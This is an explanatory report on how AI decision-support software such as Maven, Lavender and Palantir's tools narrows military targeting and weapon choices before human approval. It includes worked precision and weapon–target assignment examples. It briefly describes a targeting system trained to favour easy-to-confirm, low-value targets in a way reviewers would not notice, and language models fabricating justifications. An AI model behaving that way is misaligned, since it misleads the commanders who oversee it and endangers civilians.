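# How far autonomous military systems shape targeting and force decisions before human approval

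## How military targets are chosen and approved

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, with which weapons and for what purpose. A commander or operator (the approver) usually authorises or rejects each proposed attack. Software now does much of the work before that decision, searching drone video and intercepted communications for possible targets, ranking them, matching weapons to them and drafting plans. For more than a decade, diplomats and scholars have debated weapons that strike without a human decision. They have paid much less attention to software that prepares attacks for human approval.

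In a demonstration that the American software company Palantir published in 2023, an analyst receives an alert about unusual enemy activity and asks a chatbot which unit might be there. The chatbot answers that it is possibly an armoured battalion. The analyst then requests courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, where and when. The program lists an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, and the analyst can send these three options to a commander for approval, according to NDTV's account of reporting by Wired. Palantir was illustrating features it still planned to build, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

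Software can already generate thousands of options for attacking targets. In 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH 2, in which teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force press article by Henley, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, more than an approver would read. If the software shows the approver only three, the other 297 may be near-duplicates or plainly worse, and leaving them out would help. But the approver can't tell from those three whether that is the case.

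Narrowing occurs when earlier machine steps reduce the options and information that reach the approver. It can begin long before anyone drafts a strike plan.

### The targeting cycle

NATO forces follow a six-phase targeting process set out in the alliance's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)*. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff teach much the same six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives the fullest public account of who does what. Ekelhof sat in on targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, traces where software has entered the process.

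| Phase | What people do | What software can now do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Political leaders set goals and broad classes of permitted target; the joint force commander turns these into military tasks | Little so far, though wargaming software may influence goals indirectly |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff study, check and nominate targets; a board reviews them with the commander | Detect objects in imagery, flag people whose data resemble those of suspects, propose and rank targets |
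| 3. Weapon matching | Specialists choose the type and number of weapons and estimate civilian harm | Calculate weapon effects and likely collateral damage, recommend munitions |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander gives final approval and assigns each target to air, land, maritime or special forces | Lay out the options and the data behind them |
| 5. Execution | Tactical planners repeat the earlier steps in finer detail, then crews find, track and strike | Track targets, alert operators, rank available strike assets; an autonomous weapon can select and attack |
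| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the damage, the wider effect and the lawfulness of the attack | Help estimate damage and write after-action reports |

The phases overlap, and staffs can return to earlier ones. When a target turns up too late for the full process, staffs run a shortened version of the same steps.

Most of the choosing happens during target development. Intelligence staff first study a whole enemy system, such as an air-defence network, to find the points whose loss would matter most. This can take many months. They then check that the intelligence is correct and that each target fits the commander's objectives and complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. A target that passes becomes a target nomination, meaning a person, object or place that has been proposed for attack but not yet approved. Working groups review the nominations several times.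 A board attended by legal and political advisers then presents them to the commander, who can approve, reject or suspend each one.

Ekelhof uses this division of labour to argue that the discussion should move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. She points out that target selection starts when politicians approve classes of target and continues through several phases in which nobody fires anything, whereas the debate on autonomous weapons treats it as something a weapon does in its last seconds of flight. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. That figure is only one insider's estimate, but her argument doesn't depend on it. By the time the commander gives final approval in phase 4, other people have already written the target list. A program that determines which data those people see can therefore matter as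 much as one that releases a bomb, and "potentially even more so".

She warns that each decision in the process, whether made by a person or a program, limits the options at later steps. But she does not conclude that commanders have lost control. A process with many participants offers many chances to catch a mistake, and she thinks better information could give people more control than they had.

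### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Most of the software in the table consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets, weapons or plans but leave the decision to use force to a person. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort them by function. Some describe the situation, for example by mapping known enemy positions, some predict events, such as where a unit will probably move, and some prescribe which target to strike and with what weapon. Many do all three. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It does not have to be sophisticated, and some writers include landmines in the category.

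Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons, which *execute* targeting decisions, from decision-support systems, which *facilitate* them. With autonomous weapons, people decide in advance and in general terms, for example by fixing a type of target, and the weapon determines the particular victim. Decision-support systems help people make decisions case by case. They are used throughout the targeting cycle, whereas autonomous weapons are used only at execution.

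An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same error harms no one until a person believes its output and acts on it. The weapon's safety therefore depends on limits and off-switches, and the decision-support system's safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

The distinction between systems that leave the decision to engage to a person and systems that engage by themselves is clearer on paper than in practice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which falls into either class depending on a setting. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Some attack drones keep a human pilot until jamming cuts the radio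 link and then finish the attack alone. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss this capability as "last mile" autonomy in *Stop Saying "AI"*. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publication Janes that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the system completes the link from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval from a phone or tablet. A person still decides, but there is then little chance to catch an error before the weapon fires.

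Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision-support system also becomes a de facto autonomous weapon if operators approve whatever it presents, even when the equipment hasn't changed. Its classification then depends on how operators behave, which inspecting the software will not reveal.

### In the loop, on the loop

Discussions of human control often refer to two arrangements. Under per-action approval, a person must authorise each attack, or each significant step, before it happens, and is said to be "in the loop". Under supervised operation, the system acts unless a person intervenes to stop it, and that person is "on the loop". If an operator does nothing because they are exhausted, distracted or cut off, the strike does not happen under per-action approval but goes ahead under supervised operation. American policy, in Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over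 the use of force" without prescribing either arrangement.

Neither arrangement guarantees that the human adds much. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, goes further and calls the human in the loop a false sense of security. Her best example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from a carrier, during which the Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the stick and monitor, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. This is fair evidence that human input doesn't always help, but it applies only partly to targeting. Engineers can test a catapult launch thousands of times against a known right answer, while there is often no known answer to whether a man on a roof is a fighter, even afterwards.

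Kahn mainly worries about automation bias, which means following machine advice when it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice when it is right. The same person can move from one towards the other. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3, a later Air Force experiment, as a sceptic and came to trust the planning tools after seeing outputs that she called "about 80% solutions". Her trust is beneficial only if she can still find what those outputs lack when conditions are difficult.

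Both failures concern how people respond to advice. An approver who avoids both could still choose badly, because they can approve only the options they are shown.

### Four forms of narrowing

*Omission* is the simplest form. Detection software reports an object only when its score passes a confidence threshold, so an object that scores lower is never flagged as a possible target or a possible ambulance. Planning software leaves out whatever its designers did not think to include. In Palantir's demonstration, all three options send force against the battalion, and none is to wait and watch. Blanchard and Bruun point out that omission need not be a malfunction. These systems are meant to simplify information about the battlefield, so someone has to choose what to treat as irrelevant, and may have done so years before the war.

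Ranking influences which of the remaining options users look at first. When a tool prioritises targets, users under time pressure may not look at those lower on the list. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, can propose and rank aircraft or other assets for a strike, and public demonstrations show users comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. These criteria are sensible, but a list sorted by speed puts the fastest option first even when waiting an hour would give people time to leave the street.

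*Framing* is subtler because it changes neither the options nor their order. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between identical options when the description switches from lives saved to lives lost. Wood and colleagues apply this to target recommendations, arguing that the presentation can predispose a person to accept the machine's assessment even when the entire decision rests with that person. Labels have a similar effect. Ekelhof asks what happens when software tags an object "weapon" or a person "combatant" before any analyst has looked. The analyst then checks whether the label is wrong instead of working out what the object or person is, and the two tasks invite different amounts of effort.

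The last form, *foreclosure*, occurs when earlier decisions make an option impossible. Nadibaidze and her co-authors adopt the phrase "cascading effect" for how decisions about logistics and deployment end up influencing how forces attack. If a planning tool moved the aircraft to another base in the morning, the approver can't choose an airstrike that afternoon. Even an honest, complete and neutrally worded list would not include the option. Although a better interface can restore a hidden option, it can't make the airstrike possible again, so foreclosure is harder to fix than the other forms.

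### What human staffs already did

Commanders have depended on staffs to decide what is worth their time since long before targeting software existed. A staff officer who presents three plans has also discarded others or never thought of them. Human planning has long foreclosed options too. Ekelhof reports that NATO members ran short of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s and again in Libya in 2011. Studying an enemy's systems is slow and has to start well before a war, but it is politically awkward to study a country this way in peacetime.

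Human analysts also left out much of the available material. When Ekelhof wrote, they could process only 10 to 15 percent of what came in from drones. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, says people once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. A program that flags vehicles in video nobody would have watched shows the approver more than before, even if it misses some of them.

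In DASH 3, Henley reports, people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and evaluators judged only 48 percent of these viable and tactically valid. The best software took under a minute, and 97 percent of its courses of action met that standard. That figure describes only the best tool in the trial, and the organisers simulated weather by hand because their simulation could not fully include it. Weather had caused problems in the previous round. Major General Robert Claude said that some DASH 2 plans were not completely viable, and gave the example of failing to pick the right sensor for the weather conditions, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Still, a fair comparison is between the software and real staffs, who do not weigh every option wisely.

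Using software to do the filtering plausibly changes four things, one of which is scale. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, so the reduction in wartime may be smaller. But even a tenth of that reduction would remove many people who might have questioned a target.

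Faster planning moves the bottleneck to human review. In DASH 2, human planners produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. An approver who spends one minute on each of the ten takes 75 times as long to check them as the software took to produce them. The errors in question were subtle and take expertise to spot.

The third change is that the reasoning behind a recommendation is harder to examine. A commander can ask a staff officer what she ruled out and why, and can judge from her face how sure she is. Engineers can build software that logs the options it discards, but with many machine-learning systems even they struggle to explain a particular output.

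Shared error seems the most serious of the four, and press releases about speed rarely mention it. Two thousand people also make mistakes, but they make different ones, and some notice each other's. A model that misclassifies a certain lorry as a missile launcher will tend to do so in every video feed, for every unit that uses it. Plans on a single list can also share an error. If ten plans all rest on the same wrong assumption about the weather, an approver can compare them carefully, reject nine and still authorise a plan based on that assumption.

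## How software builds a ranked list of targets

To build a ranked list of targets, software takes in sensor data, detects and classifies objects, combines sources, scores the candidates, drops those below a threshold, then ranks and displays the rest. Each step discards something. The approver can recover some of this material with a click, but not all of it can be recovered. Errors can enter the list long before anyone reads it, and a single error can affect many entries.

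### From sensors to a map

CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and that the number has grown significantly since. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications among the sources used in the 2026 war with Iran.

The software lacks any information that no sensor recorded or that people keep in the wrong format. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examined how similar software could plan air sorties and ammunition deliveries. It found that much of the necessary data sat in individual units' PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets, and concluded that this was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. The same problem can affect targeting. If a liaison officer's spreadsheet records that families have moved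 into a warehouse, but nobody has connected it to the software, the map shows only a warehouse. The approver could send a drone to look, but would see no reason to on the map.

Computer-vision models then search the images, put a box around each object they recognise and label it, for example as a tank. Analysts can confirm or correct the label. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) recounts that Maven's models were not suited to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the team gathered more satellite images and retrained the models overnight. According to Bloomberg figures from 2024, relayed by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. Maven has improved a great deal since then, but the drop in snow is an example of a more general weakness. CSET,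 a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data.

Detection discards every object that the model fails to recognise. It can also discard the model's second-choice label, so that a box labelled "tank" doesn't show that "tractor" scored almost as high. If the military keeps the footage, an approver can review it, but would need to know which minute to watch. The technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

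The next step, fusion, joins reports that seem to concern the same object and often involves summarising. Wood and colleagues describe a tool from the company Primer that, according to its marketing, removes music and non-Russian speech from intercepted audio, translates what remains and reduces it to bullet points. An approver who reads the bullet points can't hear whether the speaker was joking. They can ask for the recording if they suspect the summary is wrong and someone has time to translate it again.

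Fusion can also hide that two reports have the same origin. Suppose that each of two independent reports triples the odds that a building is a command post. Together they multiply the odds by nine. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds should still only triple, and software that treats the reports as independent will overstate them by a factor of three. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a study that rejected a statistical method called naïve Bayes for a similar fault, because it treated an object's speed, altitude and heading as unrelated.

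Maven's users can undo part of the fusion by switching types of data on and off. In *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, Bivens describes the Pentagon's AI chief demonstrating this. It brings back the separate layers but doesn't necessarily change a score that the software calculated from all of them.

### Scores built on stand-ins

A photograph can show a tank, but not whether someone belongs to an armed group. Software that scores people therefore relies on measurable facts, called proxy labels, to stand in for membership.

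Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed Lavender, an Israeli system that scores residents of Gaza for suspected membership of an armed group. Drawing on a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, the organisation concluded that Lavender or a closely related tool uses a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with people whom the military already suspects, the "positives", and a much larger population whose status is unknown. The algorithm looks for characteristics that the suspects share and then searches for them among everyone else. A 2021 book by the unit's commander suggests that these might include belonging to a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

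People who flee bombing also change phones and addresses. A characteristic that distinguished fighters from their neighbours in peacetime can stop doing so within days of a war starting, but the software keeps adding it to people's scores.

The training data contain no group of people confirmed as civilians, so developers can't simply count how many civilians the system wrongly flags. Somebody has to investigate a sample of its results, and the estimated error rate depends on how well they do it. This is a hard objection to answer, but Human Rights Watch may be too harsh when it says that the technique relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

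Scoring reduces a person's records to one number. An approver can still see those records if the software displays them. An assumption such as "changing phones indicates membership in an armed group" is harder to challenge, because the software learned it from training data and it isn't recorded in any person's file.

### What the threshold does

Three measures describe how well software separates real targets from everything else. *Recall* is the share of real targets that it flags, *precision* is the share of flagged candidates that are real, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it flags. USENIX's *Remember the Recall* (2018) points out that raising recall also raises false positives. A lower confidence threshold makes the software flag more real targets and more non-targets.

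In an invented example, software examines 10,000 candidates, of which 200 are real targets. It has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, so it flags 180 of the 200 real targets and 196 of the 9,800 others. Only 48% of the 376 entries on its list are real targets (its precision), even though the software correctly ignored 98% of the non-targets.

The reason is that real targets are rare. If *b* is the share of candidates that are real, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

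precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, even a low *f* produces many false positives because it applies to a very large group. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes the same problem in software that looks for damaged structures in a city. If 5% of the structures are damaged, software that finds every one of them still needs a false-positive rate below 0.58% to reach 90% precision. The invented targeting software would need a rate of about 0.2% to reach the same precision, a tenth of its assumed rate.

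Suppose that a human reviewer must also approve every target. A careful reviewer who removes half of the false targets and wrongly rejects 10% of the real ones leaves 162 real and 98 false, which raises precision from 48% to 62%. If the reviewer instead rejects 10% of both kinds, precision stays at 48%, although the 38 or so rejections would look like diligence in any audit that counted them.

Neither reviewer sees the 20 real targets that the software missed. Only about one in 480 of the 9,624 candidates it didn't flag is a real target, so spot checks would rarely find one.

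The next table compares a high and a low threshold, with the same careful reviewer. The high threshold gives 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the low threshold gives 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. These numbers are also invented.

| Threshold | Flagged (real / false) | Precision before review | Approved (real / false) | Precision after review | Real targets never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
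| High | 160 / 98 | 62% | 144 / 49 | 75% | 40 |
| Original | 180 / 196 | 48% | 162 / 98 | 62% | 20 |
| Low | 190 / 490 | 28% | 171 / 245 | 41% | 10 |

With a higher threshold, the software's unreviewed list is almost the same as the list the careful reviewer produced at the original setting. With a lower threshold, the same reviewer approves 245 false targets, more than the software flagged at the original setting. The table also favors the low setting, because its figures assume that a reviewer reads 680 files as carefully as 258.

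The approval rule is the same in all three rows, so a government could truthfully say that a person authorised every strike, whichever row applied. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many civilians the list will contain. Human Rights Watch says that officers reportedly set Lavender's threshold. The 2025 yearbook of IEMed, a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, makes the general point that the threshold affects how well a campaign distinguishes fighters from civilians. CSET recommends that forces prepare to adjust software settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. This is sensible, provided that the approver knows when someone has adjusted them.

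### Reviewing the same data twice

To remove half of the false targets, the careful reviewer has to know something that the software doesn't.

Suppose a reviewer is exactly as accurate as the software, approving 90% of real targets and 2% of false ones, but relies on entirely separate evidence, such as a new drone flight over each candidate. The reviewer approves only about four of the 196 false targets, and precision rises to 98%. A second, equally accurate reviewer reads the same phone records as the software and weighs them in the same way. Because those records make the same 196 people look like fighters again, this reviewer approves all of them, and precision stays at 48%.

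These two reviewers would get identical marks in a test on randomly chosen candidates, but they differ in whether their mistakes fall on the same people as the software's mistakes. Statisticians call this overlap correlated error. Measuring it requires testing the reviewer and the software together, on cases that the software got wrong.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between the two. An analyst may know that a suspect's chat group belongs to a football club, or notice that he is 70. But the file the analyst reviews usually consists of the evidence that raised the score, and evidence that would lower it may never have entered the system.

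People and software can make different mistakes with the same data. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, describes an early case in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes during a live American raid. None of the human screeners had seen the person. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong at the time. Combining people and software was useful because the screeners were also watching the video themselves. If they had checked only the algorithm's boxes, they could still have rejected its false detections, but they could not have found anyone it missed.

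A laboratory experiment in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) supports the same conclusion. People searched images for armed individuals, with and without an object detector. The detector reduced their false alarms but did not significantly change how often they failed to look directly at a target. The detector was an early one, so the sizes of these effects may differ with current software.

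### Putting the list in order

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a ranked target list that an analyst might receive, in which each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian damage. Ranking targets by such factors requires someone to decide how much each one counts.

The weight given to each factor can change the order of the list, even when the data about the targets stays the same. In an invented example, one target is a possible missile launcher, with a confidence of 0.6 and a military value of 0.9. The other is almost certainly a supply lorry, with a confidence of 0.95 and a value of 0.4. If both factors count equally, the launcher comes first, with a score of 0.75 to the lorry's 0.675. If confidence counts for 70% and value for 30%, the lorry comes first, by 0.785 to 0.69. A factor that nobody included, such as whether the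 street will be empty by evening, has no effect on the ranking.

A system can also learn bad weights that nobody chose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers may accidentally reward a system for the wrong thing during training, so that it favours low-value targets that are easy to confirm. This would be hard to detect from approvals alone, because reviewers would confirm most of the targets they saw and the system would appear to be doing well.

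Ranking doesn't remove any targets, so it is the easiest step to reverse. An approver can scroll down the list, or sort it by another column if the software allows it, but is less likely to see the weights that set the order.

### What reaches the screen

Different users see different parts of the result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that decision-support systems tailor information to the user's role, so an air defender sees airborne threats and the units that could intercept them, while a senior commander sees unusual enemy behaviour and suggested responses. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's target-management software, describes a board on which targets move through columns from identification to strike and assessment. Someone with an imagery analyst's permissions sees only the columns relevant to that work. There are good security reasons for this,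 but the analyst has no setting that shows the other columns. Users can attach photographs and documents to a target, and the software logs changes to it, so an approver with access can reconstruct much of a nominated target's history. A similar record may not exist for a candidate that fell below the threshold.

Scores can create *false certainty*. A displayed confidence of 90% suggests that nine out of ten such targets are real. Operators can rely on that only if someone has checked earlier scores from similar conditions against what was actually there and found that they match. A model's raw scores often don't match. Summary figures can also mislead. In the invented example, the software classifies 97.8% of all candidates correctly, yet 52% of the targets on its list are false.

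Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision-makers who use an AI system's inference may be unable to see how unreliable it is. In that case, they apply the law to an account of events they can't test. The paper proposes, among other measures, a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A reader who rejects the moratorium could still accept that hidden unreliability is a problem, since a commander can't weigh a 52% chance of error if the screen doesn't show it.

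Some platforms let users ask questions in plain English, but asking why a building is on the list may not reveal how it got there. CSET warns that large language models can state wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

*Stale data* are especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because every item in the file can be genuine. For example, a photograph may be authentic and correctly labelled, but the barracks it shows may since have become a clinic. According to Palantir's brochure, the software can warn users about the "decay time of intelligence". This addresses the problem, but the warning depends on the date that someone entered. If an analyst copied an old assessment into a new record last week, the assessment may appear to be only a week old.

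### Software that looks for civilians

Militaries can also use the same technology to look for reasons not to strike. Maven's display outlines possible targets in yellow and marks friendly forces and no-strike sites, such as schools and hospitals, in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a more active version that Palantir demonstrated in June 2025. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check draws a circle around a proposed target and searches chosen data sets for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places inside it. The data sets always include the No Strike List, a global register of certain civilian facilities. Target Workbench can also use AI to detect civilians who are only temporarily in the area, using sources such as video and social media. Users confirm or reject each detection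 and can include it in the check.

This improves on a process in which planners have no time to read aid workers' reports or watch videos. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told the magazine that he embraces such tools but would not use them against a Chinese invasion force, where he expects thousands of targets a day and few civilians around the most important ones.

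Detecting targets and detecting civilians require different confidence thresholds. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that precision matters most where a false positive has severe consequences, and recall where a miss does. A civilian may be killed if a target detector gives a false positive or a civilian detector misses someone, whereas a false alarm from the civilian detector causes a delay or a lost opportunity. A cautious commander would therefore set a high threshold for calling someone a target and a low one for calling someone a civilian.

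Users of the Palantir tool choose the radius, the additional data sets and the number of checks. If they set the radius at 200 metres, a school 250 metres away produces no warning. The No Strike List can be out of date, so Palantir proposes supplementing it with newer sources such as phone locations, but these also have gaps. According to the NZ Herald, Israeli software in Gaza used drone images and phone connections to cell towers to estimate how many civilians were near a target. Human Rights Watch notes that power cuts and damaged networks make phone data less accurate. A family whose phones have run out of battery may not be counted. Human Rights Watch also found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake, which seemed to come from systems for monitoring evacuation and projecting civilian harm. The population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census.

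A search that finds no civilians can be worse than no search if it leads the approver to believe that a building is empty. They may then approve a strike that they would have delayed had they remained unsure who was inside. The display would make this mistake less likely if it listed which sources the software had searched, how old they were and which areas they didn't cover.

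## How software proposes weapons and force positions

Once a target is on the list, planners have to choose what to strike it with. Missiles are scarce, and some work better than others against a given target. Software can search the possible combinations of weapons and targets and propose the one with the highest score. Its proposals depend on the values people have given the targets and on where aircraft, sensors and ammunition already are.

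### Matching weapons to targets

Operations researchers call this choice the weapon–target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets it out as a search for the plan that destroys the most expected value. In the version where a plan can use each weapon at most once, the software maximises

Σ_j V_j (1 − Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij)

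- *i* stands for a weapon and *j* for a target.
- V_j is the value that someone has assigned to target *j*.
- p_ij is the probability that weapon *i* destroys target *j*.
- x_ij is 1 if the plan sends weapon *i* against target *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. For any one weapon, these entries can add up to no more than 1.
- Π means multiply across all weapons, and Σ means add across all targets.

The product is the chance that a target survives everything the plan sends against it, so one minus the product is the chance of destroying it. The formula multiplies that chance by the target's value and adds up the results for all targets.

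An invented example has two identical missiles and three targets. The targets are worth 10, 8 and 5, and a single missile destroys them with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. There are six ways to aim both missiles when firing them.

| Targets attacked | Expected value if the third target is worth 5 | Expected value if it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | **11.4** | 11.4 |
| Second and third | 10.9 | **11.8** |
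| First and third | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Second, with both missiles | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| First, with both missiles | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Third, with both missiles | 4.95 | 5.94 |

The best plan strikes the first two targets. If an analyst raises the third target's value from 5 to 6, the best plan strikes the second and third instead, and the first target, the most valuable, drops out. The approver may see only the new plan, which looks sensible because it sends two missiles at two targets with good odds against both. They may not know that the new plan scores only 0.4 points higher than the old one, or that the old plan would win if the first target's hit probability were 0.55 instead of 0.5. Planners probably can't estimate probabilities that precisely in war. Showing the runner-up plan and the gap between the scores would let the approver see how close the choice was.

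Software that picks the highest-scoring option tends to favour options whose scores are too high by mistake, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. In the Air Force's DASH 2 trial, software proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. A program that relies on fair-weather hit probabilities will overrate these weapons on a cloudy day and choose them too often.

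The basic formula also has no term for civilian harm or for using up a missile, so holding one back never improves a plan's score. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that assigns every weapon to exactly one target, so no plan can keep a missile in reserve. That is reasonable for the paper's subject, defence against incoming aircraft and missiles, but in an attack it would remove an option that a commander might want.

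Norkin describes a variant that subtracts the cost of each weapon. Suppose that a missile in the invented case costs 5.2, in the same units as target value, and the third target is worth 5 again. Firing at the first target adds only 5 points of expected value, so the best plan now fires one missile at the second target and keeps the other. The recommendation changed because someone assigned a cost to each missile, even though the data about the targets stayed the same.

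A planner can also require a minimum chance of success against a particular target, an option Norkin includes. If a commander wants at least a 70% chance of destroying the first target, both missiles must be assigned to it, leaving none for the other two targets. The formula gives the pair a 75% chance, assuming the missiles fail independently. If both carry the same wrong coordinates, or the same jammer defeats both, the second missile adds little or nothing.

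With three targets, an approver could check the arithmetic by hand. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ possible assignments, and no known method is fast in every case. Pytlak and colleagues report that a direct approach takes tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets, while recent methods can handle more than 10,000. These methods also revise the plan as new targets appear. An approver can still judge whether such a plan is sensible, but has to rely on the software to have found the best one.

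### What is already in position

Hit probabilities depend on where a weapon is fired from, and a plan can only use weapons that are available there. Norkin adds both to the formula by giving every weapon and target a position and every position a stock of weapons. If no small bombs are within reach, every plan that uses one is ruled out before the software begins its search.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a scenario in which an analyst selects a target and asks for strike options, and the software offers combinations of aircraft and munitions chosen to limit the risk to civilians and friendly forces. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only what is already close enough to act at once. The software returns a revised plan, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of civilian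 harm.

The software in this scenario works properly and shows the larger blast radius, so the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer can weigh it against the risk of losing the target. Doubling a blast radius quadruples the area it covers, so the larger blast could reach several neighbouring houses that the smaller one would not. But they can no longer choose the smaller, safer munition, because whoever decided that morning which aircraft would be overhead and what they would carry had already ruled it out, possibly without knowing that this target existed.

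Where sensors are sent can limit the approver's options in the same way. If the only available drone is watching another town, the approver can't use it to watch the target building for an hour and see who comes out. They have to strike on the evidence they have or let the target go. The plan that assigned the drone elsewhere may therefore affect the decision more than the strike plan does, even though moving a drone isn't usually described as a use of force.

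Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending the Maven Smart System to keep a draft ammunition order constantly up to date, using planned targets, current stocks and transport. A commander would still approve the order. Guns would be less likely to run out, but the shells would go where they were needed for the current targets. Ammunition is slow to move, so a commander who later changed the target list could find that the guns near the new targets had the wrong shells or too few.

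### The 72-hour air plan

Air forces make many of these positioning decisions days in advance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the joint air tasking cycle, a 72-hour process in which American planners turn a commander's guidance into a day of flights. The cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets.

| Stage | Hours before the day of flights begins | What planners settle |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Priorities for the air campaign |
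| Target development | 60 to 36 | A prioritised target list |
| Weapon matching and allocation | 48 to 18 | Which weapons, aircraft and crews go to which targets, and in what order |
| Orders | 18 to 12 | Routes, refuelling, call signs and radio frequencies |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Changes in response to events |
| Assessment | During the flights and afterwards | Damage, which feeds into the next target list |

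The target list locks 36 hours before the flights begin. To add a target after that, planners must take an aircraft from another mission, which can disrupt the schedules of tankers, escorts and other strikes. Planners keep only a few aircraft on call for the shortened process that handles unexpected targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two writers saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit known targets that had become urgent.

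Planners also can't know exactly which weapons and aircraft will be available on the day. Air units therefore usually promise a set number of flights with a general-purpose weapon load, and planners match these to targets. This keeps the process manageable but makes it more likely that the aircraft nearest a surprise target carries a larger weapon than the commander would have picked.

Software could let planners revisit some of these choices. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the allocation stage to parcel companies' daily scheduling, and expect software to produce a schedule in minutes. With human review, the stage might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. Software could also work out how a late target would affect the rest of the plan and show planners what they would have to give up. It might also prevent some lethal mistakes. Planners now share separate copies of spreadsheets,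 so someone using an old copy can attack a site that has since moved to the no-strike list.

They are less optimistic about software choosing the weapon for each target and planning the mission in detail, which they think still requires experienced people. They also warn that commanders who see how fast the software is may cut the time and staff available for judgement. The hours saved could be used to strike sooner, but the approver would have more room to choose only if they were used to review the plan more carefully.

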